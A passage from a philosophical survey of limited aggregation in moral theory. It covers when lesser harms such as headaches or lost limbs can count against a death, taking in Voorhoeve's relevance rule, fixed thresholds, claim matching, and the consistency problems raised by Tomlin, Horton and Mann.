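To explain why disabling happens, Zhang compares two ways of destroying a Rembrandt. A parent struggling to provide for her family sells the painting to a buyer known to want it destroyed. She may have misjudged how valuable it is, but her family's needs can count against preserving a painting. Someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table, however, doesn't understand what kind of value it has. Zhang thinks that letting someone die to prevent headaches is the same kind of mistake, because a headache cannot count against saving a life. He can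 accept that preventing enough headaches would produce more total well-being, because he denies only that this total settles what the manager should do.

Paraplegia is serious enough that a complaint about it still counts when a life is at stake. Zhang then uses an idea of equal consideration to explain how the numbers can matter without a group complaint. Suppose a rescuer saves A and lets B and C die. The rescuer has treated A's life as important enough to justify losing two others. B's life is just as important, and saving B along with C would have meant losing only one life. B can therefore complain that the rescuer gave his life less consideration than A's, and so can C.

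For unequal harms, Zhang says that what a rescuer is willing to give up for each person should not be out of proportion to what that person has at stake. A rescuer who lets ten thousand people become paraplegic to save one life, but would not make even a much smaller sacrifice to spare any one of them, violates this requirement. Headache sufferers can't make the same complaint, because their interests carry no weight against a life.

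Zhang and Scanlon disagree about whether each person in the larger group has a stronger complaint as the group grows. If the rescuer lets a million people die to save A, Zhang thinks that B has a stronger complaint than he would have had in a group of two, because the rescuer has undervalued his life even more. Scanlon thinks that each person's reason to live stays the same, and that the wrong is greater only because the rescuer wrongs more people. Taurek could reject Zhang's argument because it assumes that two deaths are a greater loss than one, which he denied.

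Circularity is less of a problem for Zhang, who uses moral ideas such as respect and equal consideration without trying to explain all wrongness through reasonable rejection. But his main examples set trivial interests against a human life, and Jones isn't going to die. To cover Jones, Zhang would have to say that a few minutes of football can't count against relief from agony either, which seems plausible. It is harder to say whether a hundred million viewers should miss fifteen minutes of the match to spare someone an hour of toothache, and comparisons with stamps and wobbly tables don't help much.

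## How can some lesser claims count and others not?

Scanlon and Zhang both hold that some harms are too small to count against a much greater one, but neither gives the manager of the health service a rule for identifying those harms. Voorhoeve proposed such a rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims, in 2014, and most later versions of limited aggregation start from it.

### A rule in five steps

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
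2. Claims compete if the manager cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off its holder would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant if, and only if, it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The manager should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total strength of relevant claims.

Someone who adds up all claims but gives extra weight to the worse off could accept everything here except step 4 and the word "relevant" in step 5.

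For example, suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paraplegia 40, and a claim to avoid a one-day headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. When a life is at stake, the cut-off is 10, so paraplegia counts. The manager should save the life rather than prevent two cases of paraplegia, which have a total strength of 80, but should prevent three cases, which have a total of 120, rather than save the life. A headache falls below the cut-off, so the manager leaves headaches out before adding anything up, even if there are a billion of them with a total strength of ten million.

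Headaches are irrelevant only when they compete with a much stronger claim. Against a bruised toe with a strength of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.005, so headaches count, and six of them outweigh the toe.

The cut-off also limits how many relevant claims it can take to outweigh a stronger one, so people can't choose the line in step 4 and the exchange rate in step 5 independently. If each relevant claim is at least a tenth as strong as the stronger one, eleven are always enough. Someone who thinks it takes more than a thousand cases of paraplegia to outweigh a death must therefore put the cut-off below a thousandth, and it is then a little odd to describe paraplegia as close to death in strength.

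The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that public health systems already spend money on minor ailments when it could save lives, and that few people protest. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious. In a large population, some colds will turn into life-threatening lung infections, so some of the people protected by a treatment for colds have relevant claims. People may also be willing to pay more for a health service that covers common complaints, in which case treating those complaints doesn't use money that would otherwise save lives.

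Neither reply applied in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poor Americans. The budget was unlikely to grow if the scheme covered more minor ailments. The officials put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged. Voorhoeve counts this outrage as support for his rule. The outrage is evidence against full aggregation, but someone who refused to add claims at all would have been just as angry.

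### What people may do for themselves

Step 4 needs a reason for drawing the line in one place rather than another. Voorhoeve looks for it in what people may do for themselves. Suppose a man will become paraplegic unless he uses his own resources to prevent it, and the same resources would cure a stranger's fatal illness. Nobody is to blame for either threat, and nobody else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but he may use the resources for himself. If he faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger. Voorhoeve concludes that paraplegia is relevant to death and a headache is not.

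More generally, the manager should imagine being the person with the weaker claim, with as much concern for himself as morality permits and only as much concern for strangers as it requires. If he could then put his own claim first, the claim is relevant. The person's actual feelings make no difference, so a man's willingness to let a stranger die to escape a headache does not make his claim relevant.

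When the manager considers each headache sufferer in this way, he finds that each ought to put the stranger's life first, so there is no conflict to settle by adding up claims. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, uses this to answer complaints. If a headache sufferer could not justifiably have put herself first with her own medicine, she can hardly object when somebody with no special concern for her doesn't put her first either.

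Taurek also began with what people may do for themselves. He inferred that a stranger may favor David because David may favor himself, and Parfit replied that such permissions belong only to the person whose welfare is at stake. Voorhoeve doesn't make Taurek's inference, and for him the manager still may not prevent one person's paraplegia rather than another's death. He uses the personal permission only to decide that paraplegia counts in the calculation, where its strength is 40 against 100 for death.

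But a milder version of Parfit's point still applies. If the permission belongs only to the person facing paraplegia, it is not obvious why an impartial manager's decision about what to take into account should depend on it. *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (Tadros 2019) defends limited aggregation without appealing to the permission. According to *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (Hart 2022), Tadros treats relevance as "morally basic", one example of how a consideration can gain or lose moral force depending on what else is at stake. Zhang's disabling is a similar idea. Kamm rejects the permission test too, and gives more attention to the perspective of the person with the stronger claim.

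If relevance is treated as basic, there is no need to explain why a personal permission matters to a manager. But then only people's judgements about particular cases determine which lesser claims are relevant, and full aggregators dispute those judgements.

John Halstead, another critic, thinks Voorhoeve's test has the same weakness, because anyone can adjust a theory until it produces the verdicts they started with. Voorhoeve answers that moral philosophers ordinarily test principles against confident judgements about cases and revise each in light of the other, so using the cases as partial support for the principle is not a fault. Halstead also objects that the headache sufferers give way only if the manager compares claims one at a time, which a full aggregator would refuse to do. Voorhoeve concedes that the test doesn't justify comparing claims in this way. The test is for people who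 already think that both adding and comparing have some authority, and it shows them which departures from the strongest claim are especially serious. Van Gils's thesis discusses Schönherr's related charge that the test begs the question.

Voorhoeve's reply is fair, though it will not persuade someone who accepts full aggregation. The test is also more independent than Halstead allows, because it can produce verdicts that defenders of limited aggregation may not want. Taurek thought a man may keep his arm rather than save a stranger's life, and Parfit was willing to agree. If they are right, the test implies that enough lost arms outweigh a death. Kamm sets a much higher threshold, and holds that in some kinds of decision even paraplegia is not relevant to death. Researchers have surveyed the public to find out whether people's judgements about self-sacrifice are related to their judgements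 about aggregation.

### A fixed threshold

Another approach is to judge whether each claim is serious in its own right, instead of comparing claims with each other. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a single threshold. Claims above it are all relevant to one another, and claims below it never count against those above it.

They use Liao's theory of fundamental conditions to help place the threshold. These conditions are the goods, capacities and options that human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as friendship, learning and creative work. Death, paralysis and the loss of a finger are above the threshold because they take away some of these conditions. Liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it. A mild headache could be on either side, depending on whether it comes from a brain tumour or from eating ice cream too fast.

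The list goes beyond health to include a person's capacity to control the direction of his or her own life, so a large enough loss of influence could be above the threshold. But the theory distinguishes fundamental conditions, such as being able to make friends, from more ambitious capacities, such as having the charm to become mayor.

Because a claim's status no longer depends on the claims it competes with, Liao and Lim avoid several consistency problems that affect Voorhoeve's rule. But their view has two counterintuitive results. If a one-inch cut is just bad enough to interfere with the body's basic functions, it is relevant to death, and enough such cuts outweigh a life. A person about to lose a limb also takes priority over a million people who could each receive a million dollars to spend on luxuries. Liao and Lim accept both results, and defend the second by saying that nobody has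 a duty to hand out money for luxuries, however much good it would do.

Liao and Lim's view of smaller claims is harder to accept. If a doctor could prevent liver spots in either five people or ten, they think the doctor may help either group, because claims below the threshold never create a duty. They acknowledge that some people will disagree, and describe another version of the theory that requires helping the ten. The version they prefer gives little guidance when nobody has anything serious to lose, which is the case in a great many ordinary policy decisions.

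### Does the line have to be sharp?

David Lefkowitz considered a threshold like this one and rejected it as arbitrary. Harms vary continuously, so any line will separate some harms that are almost equally bad, and they will count very differently with no apparent reason for the difference.

Liao and Lim answer that the line is based on a principle, since being able to pursue a good life is morally important in a way that a centimetre of skin is not. The principle may be vague, but so are many useful distinctions. Orange and red are different colours, even though a light that changes slowly from one to the other has no obvious moment of change. Most people who forbid killing one person to save two would permit it to save some enormous number, but they can't say what that number is. Voorhoeve's rule is no more exact. Someone who thinks that a ten-second headache is irrelevant to a lifelong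 one, but that a much longer headache is relevant, has to admit that there is a change somewhere in between.

A fixed threshold creates a problem that a comparative rule avoids. If a one-inch cut is just above the threshold and a 0.9-inch cut is just below it, a doctor should treat one person with the longer cut rather than any number of people with the shorter one. Liao and Lim say that the two cuts are less alike than they look, because the longer one affects basic functions and the shorter one is only unpleasant. Someone who doubts that the body has such a sharp cutoff can make the threshold fuzzy, so that there is no definite answer about whether cuts between half an inch and an inch and a half are above it.

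Under Voorhoeve's rule, nearly equal harms are always relevant to each other, but they can count very differently against a much worse harm. On the figures above, eleven claims with a strength of 10 outweigh a death, but a billion claims with a strength of 9.9 do not. The permission test explains why there is a line at all, and the comparison with colours shows that a blurred line can still be real. Neither explains why so much should depend on which side of the line a claim falls. Defenders of limited aggregation can say only that both alternatives, letting headaches outweigh a life or ignoring paraplegia, are worse.

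### Strong enough compared with what?

In Voorhoeve's examples, each side has one kind of claim. Patients in a real programme differ from each other, and Tomlin noticed that this makes step 4 ambiguous.

Suppose a claim to keep a hand has a strength of 5. That is enough to count against paraplegia, where the cut-off is 4, but not against death, where it is 10. One programme would save two people from death and nine others from losing a hand. The other would prevent six cases of paraplegia. Under what Tomlin calls Anchor by Strength, the manager compares the claims to keep a hand with the strongest claims in the whole decision, which are the claims to life. The hand claims then don't count, and preventing the paraplegias wins by 240 to 200. Under what he calls Anchor by Competition, the manager compares the hand claims only with the strongest claims on the other side, which are the claims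 to avoid paraplegia. The hand claims now count, and the programme that saves lives wins by 245 to 240.

Voorhoeve's wording, "the strongest competing claim", fits Anchor by Competition better, but he had set mixed groups aside for simplicity. Tomlin argues that both readings have implausible results. Under Anchor by Competition, adding equal claims to both sides can change the decision. Under Anchor by Strength, adding a claim to one side can make that side lose.

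Either way, a claim is relevant or irrelevant for the whole decision, so philosophers call these views global. Tadros defends local relevance, on which a claim too weak to count against one competing claim may still count against another. Aart van Gils and Tomlin developed this into a procedure they call Sequential Claims Matching. As Hart explains, the manager starts with the strongest claim, matches it against relevant claims on the other side, and sets the matched claims aside. The strongest remaining claim becomes the new standard of relevance, and the manager repeats the process.

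In the example, the two deaths match five cases of paraplegia, since each group totals 200. One case of paraplegia remains, and the nine lost hands are relevant to it. They outweigh it by 45 to 40, so the manager should choose the programme that saves lives. Matching can also leave a fraction of a case, since a single death would match two and a half cases of paraplegia. Van Gils lists such partial leftovers among the ambiguities of the method.

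Rüger (2020), in *Aggregation with Constraints*, makes a more modest change to full aggregation. If one person has much more at stake than anyone on the other side, the manager should help that person. Otherwise the manager should bring about the best outcome, counting everything. Suppose one person faces death, and on the other side are one person facing paraplegia and 7,000 with headaches. Voorhoeve would leave out the headaches and save the life, because the death counts for 100 and the paraplegia for 40. For Rüger, if a death is not much worse than paraplegia, the headaches count as well and bring the other side's total to 110, so the manager should not save the life. The headaches change the outcome only because someone with a serious claim is on the same side.

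### Steuwer's veto

Steuwer also matches claims from the strongest down, but as a safeguard, he holds that each person the manager fails to save is entitled to a respectful explanation. The manager can tell a dying patient that the money went to prevent many cases of paraplegia, but saying that it went to prevent headaches would trivialize what the patient is about to lose.

He draws two conditions from this. First, a claim can balance another only if it is relevant to that other claim, as in local matching. Second, anyone with a strong claim may veto counting claims that are irrelevant to it if counting them would leave that person without help.

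Steuwer illustrates the view with severe, moderate and mild impairments. Ten moderate claims balance one severe claim, and ten mild claims balance one moderate claim. Mild claims are relevant to moderate ones but not to severe ones.

| Case | Group A | Group B | Matching without a veto | Steuwer's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 severe, 1 moderate | 10 moderate, 11 mild | Save B | Save A |
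| Two | 1 severe, 11 mild | 11 moderate | Save A | Save A |
| Three | 1 severe, 11 mild | 11 moderate, 2 mild | Save B | Save B |

In Case One, the severe claim balances the ten moderate claims in Group B. Eleven mild claims would then outweigh the moderate claim left in Group A, and the severely impaired person would lose because of them. He vetoes them, so Group A wins. In Case Two, the mild claims are on his side and balance the eleventh moderate claim, so he has no reason to veto them. In Case Three, a veto would not help him, because the eleven moderate claims would outweigh his claim even without the mild ones.

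Under the veto, mild claims count when they help the person with the strongest claim but sometimes don't count when they hurt that person. Steuwer thinks this is fair because, within any one decision, either all claims of the same kind count or none do, whichever side they are on. He also denies that the severely impaired person uses one claim twice, first to balance and then to veto. When the claims of two equally ill patients balance, a doctor must still save one of them, so a balanced claim still has some force.

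### Kamm's sore throat

In Kamm's best-known test of these views, a drug can save only one of two dying people, Albert or Betty. The treatment that would save Betty would also cure Collin's sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be wrong to choose who lives on the basis of Collin's sore throat.

This differs from the case of Alan, Bob and Christine, because Christine's life was at stake. A sore throat is irrelevant to Albert's death, so Voorhoeve's rule and Steuwer's veto both leave a tie. Under local matching, Albert's and Betty's claims cancel out and Collin's is unopposed, so the rescuer must save Betty. Van Gils and Tomlin accept this as a minor drawback of their view. Steuwer lists Campbell Brown, who wrote *Is Close Enough Good Enough?* (2020), among those who doubt Kamm's verdict. The doubters have a point, since either Albert or Betty will die whatever the rescuer does, so saving Betty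 doesn't trade a life for a sore throat.

Hart agrees with Kamm but thinks more serious harms should be able to break a tie. He imagines a doctor who has decided to help one dying man in Ward A rather than prevent a hundred people in Ward B from losing a hand. Just before the doctor acts, another dying patient arrives in Ward B. Hart thinks the doctor should now choose Ward B instead of tossing a coin.

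| Choice | Voorhoeve's rule | Local matching | Steuwer's view | Hart's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One life, or 100 hands | Save the life | Save the life | Save the life | Save the life |
| One life, or one life and 100 hands | Tie | Save the life and the hands | Tie | Save the life and the hands |
| One life, or one life and a sore throat | Tie | Save the life and cure the throat | Tie | Tie |

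Van Gils and Tomlin suggest a possible amendment, under which a leftover claim counts only if it is relevant to the weakest claim already matched. This excludes the sore throat claim, but Hart points out that it also excludes the claims of those who would lose hands. He proposes separating two kinds of relevance, so that a claim can be too weak to count against saving a life but still strong enough to count against giving someone an equal chance of rescue.

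Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, give the clearest reason for this distinction. If the rescuer would otherwise have tossed a coin, letting Collin's claim decide takes away Albert's fair 50 per cent chance of living. A claim can therefore break the tie only if it is of a kind that could balance that chance. On the earlier figures, if a 50 per cent chance of life has half the strength of a claim to life itself, the chance is worth 50 and the cut-off is 5. A lost hand therefore just qualifies, but a sore throat no worse than a headache does not.

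The explanation has the surprising implication that a sore throat could decide who lives when enough people are dying. If the rescuer can save only one of a thousand, a fair lottery gives each person a chance worth 0.1, and the cut-off falls to 0.01, low enough for a sore throat to count. Bourguignon and Mossé think this may be acceptable, since each person loses so little by missing the lottery. But they also consider the view that a fair chance of life matters a great deal, however slim it is. On that view, letting a sore throat decide among a thousand people would be worse than letting it decide between two, because it would deprive many more people of a fair chance.

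## Do these rules stay consistent when groups are mixed or options are added?

Under Voorhoeve's rule, whether a claim counts depends on what else is at stake. This is harmless in a choice between one death and a billion headaches. But when people on the same side have different things to lose, or there are more than two programmes, small changes can reverse the decision in ways that are hard to defend.

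### A billion extra people

Tomlin shows this with a two-stage case that uses the one-tenth cut-off. One person in Group A faces death, a claim of 100. Ten people in Group B face severe impairments, a claim of 10.05 each. The cut-off is 10, so the impairments count, and the manager should save Group B because its claims total 100.5 against Group A's 100. Then one person facing a mild impairment, a claim of 1.01, joins Group A, and a billion people facing the same impairment join Group B.

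Under Anchor by Competition, the newcomer's claim in Group A counts because it competes only with the severe impairments in Group B, where the cut-off is 1.005. The claims of the billion newcomers in Group B don't count because they compete with a death, where the cut-off is 10.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death: 100 | 10 severe impairments: 100.5 |
| Newcomers | 1 mild impairment, which counts | 1 billion mild impairments, which don't count |
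| Total that counts at the end | 101.01 | 100.5 |

The manager should now save Group A, although Group B gained a billion times as much. This violates what Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in deciding whom to save. Weaker claims can even count while stronger ones don't. If the billion people faced something five times as bad, their claims would still be below 10.

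Defenders of limited aggregation often explain odd results by appealing to respect for the person with the most at stake. That appeal doesn't seem to help here. The manager was already prepared to let the dying person die to help the ten, and nobody thought this disrespectful. Letting that person die to help the same ten and a billion others can hardly be more disrespectful.

Anchor by Strength avoids the problem. The manager compares every claim with the death, so the mild impairments count on neither side and Group B still wins. But Tomlin has a second case, in which a lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairments or ten facing severe ones. The hundred's claims total 101 and the ten's total 100.5, so the crew's ethics adviser sends them to the hundred. On the way, they learn that a dying person is also with the hundred. The cut-off rises from 1.005 to 10, so the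 hundred mild claims no longer count. The dying person's claim of 100 is less than the ten's total of 100.5, so the adviser tells the crew to turn around and go to the ten.

This breaks the Principle of Addition, which says that adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth saving. Tomlin tried to repair the rule by saying that once a claim counts, every claim at least as strong counts too. Under that rule, someone who would be saved from death rather than many people being spared mild impairments can lose because a person with a mild impairment joins his side. The newcomer's claim counts against the equally mild claims on the other side, so those claims count too, and 101 of them are enough to outweigh the two people.

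Tomlin suspects that no choice of anchor can satisfy both principles. If different claims are judged by different standards, equal claims can end up with unequal weight, and if all claims are judged by one standard, adding a claim can change that standard. He had accepted the relevance view until he worked out these cases. Mann (2020) replied in *The Relevance View* that the view's internal logic is sound, and defends Anchor by Competition.

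Local matching gives better answers in both cases. The death cancels all but 0.5 of the severe impairments' total, and the manager then compares what is left. In the first case, a billion mild claims outweigh one, so Group B wins. In the second, the hundred mild claims easily outweigh the remaining 0.5, and the lifeboat keeps going.

### Two losing groups that win together

Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raised a problem for matching too, which he considered fatal to every form of limited aggregation. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) restates his argument with four harms. Suppose that death has a strength of 8, paraplegia 4, a lost limb 2 and a lost finger 1, and that a claim counts against another if it is at least a quarter as strong. Lost limbs then count against death, and lost fingers count against paraplegia but not against death.

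A hospital can send its staff to only one of two wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger, so the staff should go to Ward A. Before they leave, a hundred patients facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five patients who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward B.

If the manager matches the strongest claims first, as Van Gils and Tomlin do in one version of their view, the five lost limbs outweigh the death by 10 to 8, and the thousand lost fingers outweigh the hundred paraplegias by 1,000 to 400. The staff should therefore switch to Ward B, even though Ward A has just received more new patients than Ward B, and with worse conditions. This is the first horn of the dilemma, where a losing group wins even though its rival received the larger addition. The case with the billion newcomers is another example.

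The manager can avoid this result by staying with Ward A. But that choice conflicts with what he should do if the same patients were in four separate wards.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1 death, or 5 lost limbs | Save the limbs |
| 100 paraplegias, or 1,000 lost fingers | Save the fingers |
| 1 death and 100 paraplegias, or 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Prevent the death and the paraplegias |

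On the second horn of the dilemma, two groups lose separately but win when the hospital merges them. This violates Weak Additivity, the principle that if A is preferable to B, and C to D, then A and C together are preferable to B and D together.

Hart argues that this isn't really a dilemma, because relevance views face the second horn whatever they do about the first. If the same four groups are paired differently, the manager should prevent the death rather than the thousand lost fingers, which are irrelevant to it, and the hundred paraplegias rather than the five lost limbs. If he saves the limbs and fingers in the merged case, he goes against these two decisions instead of the two in the table. Since he violates Weak Additivity either way, he may as well avoid the first horn.

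### Is the second horn tolerable?

To stay with Ward A, the manager needs a different way of matching. Hart proposes Match by Closeness, which matches each claim, where possible, with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. A lost limb is closer to paraplegia than to death, so in the merged wards the manager sets the five lost limbs against a few of the paraplegias. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, and the fingers don't count. The idea is that patients who lose out deserve the best explanation available. Someone who will be paralysed can more easily accept this because others faced something similar than because others would have lost fingers.

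Merging the wards therefore changes which claims are matched against each other. Hart compares this to football, where a team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. The comparison shows only that Weak Additivity can fail when the parts affect each other. The explanation for why it fails here has to come from the preference for close matches, which does provide a reason, though not one a full aggregator would accept.

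It also helps explain why the first horn is worse. A hundred paraplegias are both more numerous and individually worse than five lost limbs, so nothing about the additions favours Ward B. In the merged case, by contrast, the side with the worse harms has fewer of them. Limited aggregation is a view about when greater numbers matter, so it isn't surprising that the answer can change.

Horton's example is meant to show that accepting the second horn is absurd. A rescuer has two buttons on her left, one to prevent the death and one to prevent the lost limbs, and two on her right, one to prevent the paraplegias and one to prevent the lost fingers. She can press one button in each pair. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she seems to face two decisions and should save the limbs and then the fingers. If her arms were slightly longer, it would be permissible for her to prevent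 the death and the paraplegias with a single movement.

Hart answers that the length of her arms is irrelevant. If pressing a button on the left leaves her free to press either button on the right, she has two decisions to make, even if she makes them at the same time. If the buttons are wired together so that saving the limbs prevents her from helping the people who face paraplegia, she has only one decision to make.

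This deals with the arms, but some of the problem remains in a variation. Suppose one hospital can prevent either the death or the lost limbs, and another can prevent either the paraplegias or the lost fingers. If a manager runs both and may choose freely in each, Hart's answer implies that she should save the limbs and the fingers. But if the health ministry will fund only two packages, one preventing the death and the paraplegias and the other saving the limbs and the fingers, it implies that she should choose the first. Her choice changes even though both packages were already available and the ministry only removed the other two combinations.

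A defender could say that the dying patient competed only with the five people in the same hospital until the ministry tied the two decisions together. That's a reasonable reply if the hospitals have nothing to do with each other, but it is less convincing when one person makes both decisions and can see the combined result. I think most people attracted to limited aggregation would agree that the second horn is tolerable, but it has a real drawback, because which of two packages is right can depend on what other packages are available.

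Horton later extended his argument against limited aggregation to series of decisions. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the extended argument depends on principles about choosing over time that defenders of limited aggregation can reject.

### Adding a third option

The problem with adding options was known before Tomlin and Horton wrote. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, illustrates it with a choice between saving one person from death, a hundred from serious injury and a million from headaches. Suppose the strengths of their individual claims are 100, 10 and 1, and these headaches are bad enough to count against an injury but not against a death.

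If the manager compares two options at a time, the injuries beat the death by 1,000 to 100, and the headaches beat the injuries by 1,000,000 to 1,000. But the death beats the headaches, because headaches are irrelevant to a death. The comparisons form a cycle, so whichever option the manager chooses, another beats it.

Under Voorhoeve's rule, the manager avoids the circle by considering all three options together. Because a life is at stake, the headaches don't count, and the manager should prevent the injuries. If saving the life weren't an option, the manager should prevent the headaches instead. Adding the option of saving the life therefore reverses the choice between injuries and headaches, even though the manager doesn't take that option.

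John Halstead, like Parfit before him, objected that this violates two basic requirements of rational choice. One is transitivity, which requires that if the headaches beat the injuries and the injuries beat the death, the headaches beat the death. The other is that an option the manager rejects shouldn't affect the choice between the remaining two.

Tomlin thinks defenders have good answers to both charges. Temkin, who ranks outcomes, has to deny that "better than" is transitive, which is a lot to give up. Someone whose view is about whom to help doesn't have to deny this, because even a utilitarian's choices can form a circle. Suppose three candidates, Xavier, Yusuf and Zoe, compete for a prize. Everyone else would be happiest if Xavier won, then Yusuf, then Zoe, but Zoe would be utterly miserable if she lost to Xavier in particular. In contests between two candidates, a utilitarian might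 choose Xavier over Yusuf, Yusuf over Zoe, and Zoe over Xavier.

The utilitarian will say that giving Xavier the prize is a different option when it makes Zoe miserable. Voorhoeve similarly says that preventing the headaches when the manager could save a man's life instead is a different option from preventing them when nobody's life is at stake. In his view, it would be disrespectful to let the man die for the sake of headaches, but not for the sake of preventing a hundred serious injuries.

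Anyone could excuse any inconsistency by drawing finer distinctions between the options, so this answer is only as good as its appeal to respect, which is plausible here. But Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems with requiring people to make cyclical choices.

### Comparing options in pairs

Mann accepts that Voorhoeve's rule is consistent, but thinks it gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose the manager can save one person from death, prevent a thousand serious injuries, or prevent 999 serious injuries and a million headaches. The last option beats each of the others in a direct comparison. Yet under Voorhoeve's rule, the death makes the headaches irrelevant to the whole decision, so the manager should prevent the thousand injuries. A million people then get headaches so that one more person can avoid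 a serious injury, although eleven headaches would normally outweigh that injury.

Respect for the dying person doesn't seem to require this. The 999 injuries outweigh the death even without the headaches, which matter only to the choice between the two larger programmes.

An extra option can also make it unclear how strong a claim is. In another of Mann's cases, there are two options. In one, a woman is in full health and a million people have headaches. In the other, she dies and the million are perfectly well. Now add a third option that would kill all of them. Nobody would choose it, but if we measure each claim from the worst that could happen to a person, the million people now have their lives at stake. Each has a claim of strength 99 to surviving with a headache and a claim of strength 100 to surviving without one. All these claims count, and the total strength of the satisfied claims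 is higher if the woman dies.

Measuring in small steps doesn't help, because her claim to life then breaks up into a hundred claims, each no stronger than a claim to avoid a headache. Mann proposes measuring claims, and deciding whether they are relevant, only when comparing two particular options. Between the first two options, each of the million has only a headache at stake, so the manager should save the woman.

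If one option survives every comparison, the manager should choose it. If the comparisons go in a circle, so that each option loses to another, Mann looks at how badly each one loses, measured by how much relevant strength it still has against the option that beats it.

| Option | Loses to | Relevant strength it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 1 death | The injuries | 100 |
| Prevent 100 serious injuries | The headaches | 1,000 |
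| Prevent 1 million headaches | The death | 0 |

The manager should therefore prevent the injuries. An option that loses to several others is judged by its worst defeat, so a smaller defeat by a programme for two million headaches doesn't improve the standing of a programme for a million.

Campbell Brown proposed a more permissive rule, under which the manager may choose any option in the circle. Mann objects that this allows the manager to prevent the headaches, which seems as wrong as it did when the only alternative was saving the life. Choosing the option with the smallest margin of defeat would be worse, because the manager would then have to prevent the headaches. They lose by only 100, compared with 900 for the death and 999,000 for the injuries.

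Mann's rule doesn't fully answer Halstead's objection, since adding the option of saving a life still reverses the choice between injuries and headaches. But it allows such reversals only where the comparisons form a circle, and it removes the ones that were hardest to justify.

### Budgets

Health services rarely choose between whole groups. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million to spend. Two patients need operations costing $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills costing a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could treat any two of these people, so no two claims compete in Voorhoeve's sense, and strictly speaking his rule doesn't apply.

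Suppose the hospital can save a dying patient very cheaply and must then divide the rest of its money between a few expensive treatments for severe impairments and many cheap ones for mild impairments. Comparing budgets in pairs gives a better answer here than the obvious extension of the rule, which compares every claim with the strongest one present. The patient survives under both budgets, so she has no claim against either. The obvious extension would exclude the mild impairments because her claim is so much stronger, which makes little sense when she will live anyway.

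A hospital can spend $500,000 either on an operation to save one patient's life or on preventing twenty severe impairments, though preventing ten would be enough to outweigh the death. Tomlin isn't sure whether the hospital may prevent only ten and spend the other $250,000 on mild impairments. Respect for the dying patient might require only that enough serious claims be on the other side, or it might forbid spending any of the money on trivial ones. The people he asked disagreed.

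### Which versions survive?

Voorhoeve's original rule works for two uniform groups, but once the groups are mixed, neither way of choosing the claim against which others are judged is believable. Matching the strongest claims first fails in Horton's wards case. Steuwer's veto does better there because it lets the dying patient exclude claims about lost fingers, though Hart thinks a version of the dilemma's first horn also applies to Steuwer's view.

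Match by Closeness avoids the first horn, and Mann's procedure extends limited aggregation to longer lists of options. Mann decides each pair using Anchor by Competition, which makes her procedure vulnerable to the case of the billion newcomers, but it would combine well with Hart's matching, which could decide the pairs while the rest of her procedure stays the same. Mann (2026) concludes in her doctoral thesis that the relevance view withstands its critics' objections, and explores applying it to choices about which future people will exist. Her conclusion seems about right for the combined version, provided its defenders admit that the best choice between two programmes sometimes depends on a third.

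A fixed threshold like Liao and Lim's doesn't have this problem. If the manager adds up all the claims above the line and uses the smaller ones only to break ties, the ranking never goes in a circle, and merging groups never reverses it. But then one claim just above the line outweighs any number just below it, and Mann doubts that such a view still counts as a relevance view. Full aggregation is consistent without a line, but it lets the young adult die if there are enough headaches.

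## What happens when the same small trade is repeated?

The manager of a health service faces similar choices between programmes year after year, often involving the same people. A rule can give a sensible answer every time, and the choices together can still lead to a result that nobody wants.

### From one death to many headaches

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. One death seems less bad than some very large number of mutilations. Those mutilations are less bad than an even larger number of slightly less severe injuries, and the chain continues through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches. If each harm in the chain is less bad than the next, one death is less bad than the headaches.

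Suppose five harms have strengths of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, where the first is a death and the last is a one-day headache. Under Voorhoeve's rule with a cut-off of one tenth, 11 cases of one harm outweigh one case of the next more serious harm. The manager should therefore prevent 11 serious injuries rather than one death, 121 lesser injuries rather than the 11 serious ones, and so on down to 14,641 headaches. But under the same rule, the manager should save the life rather than prevent any number of headaches.

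Defenders of the rule can't reject any link in this chain, because each harm is strong enough to count against the one before it, so they have to reject the final inference that joins the links. People who accept a fixed threshold, like Liao and Lim, can instead reject the link where the harms drop below the threshold.

Norcross thinks breaking the chain at any point is implausible. If the chain breaks at death, then one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds a break further down even harder to believe.

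Anyone who ranks outcomes but rejects the final inference is left with a circle like the one in Mann's example, and has to deny that "better than" is transitive. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley choosing among three tracks, which would kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people a mild headache. On this view, whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

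For people whose view is only about whom to help, Mann's procedure for circles would have the driver cause the headaches, which seems right. But the procedure works because the driver sees all the tracks at once, and a manager who meets the options one pair at a time can't do that.

### Driving for convenience

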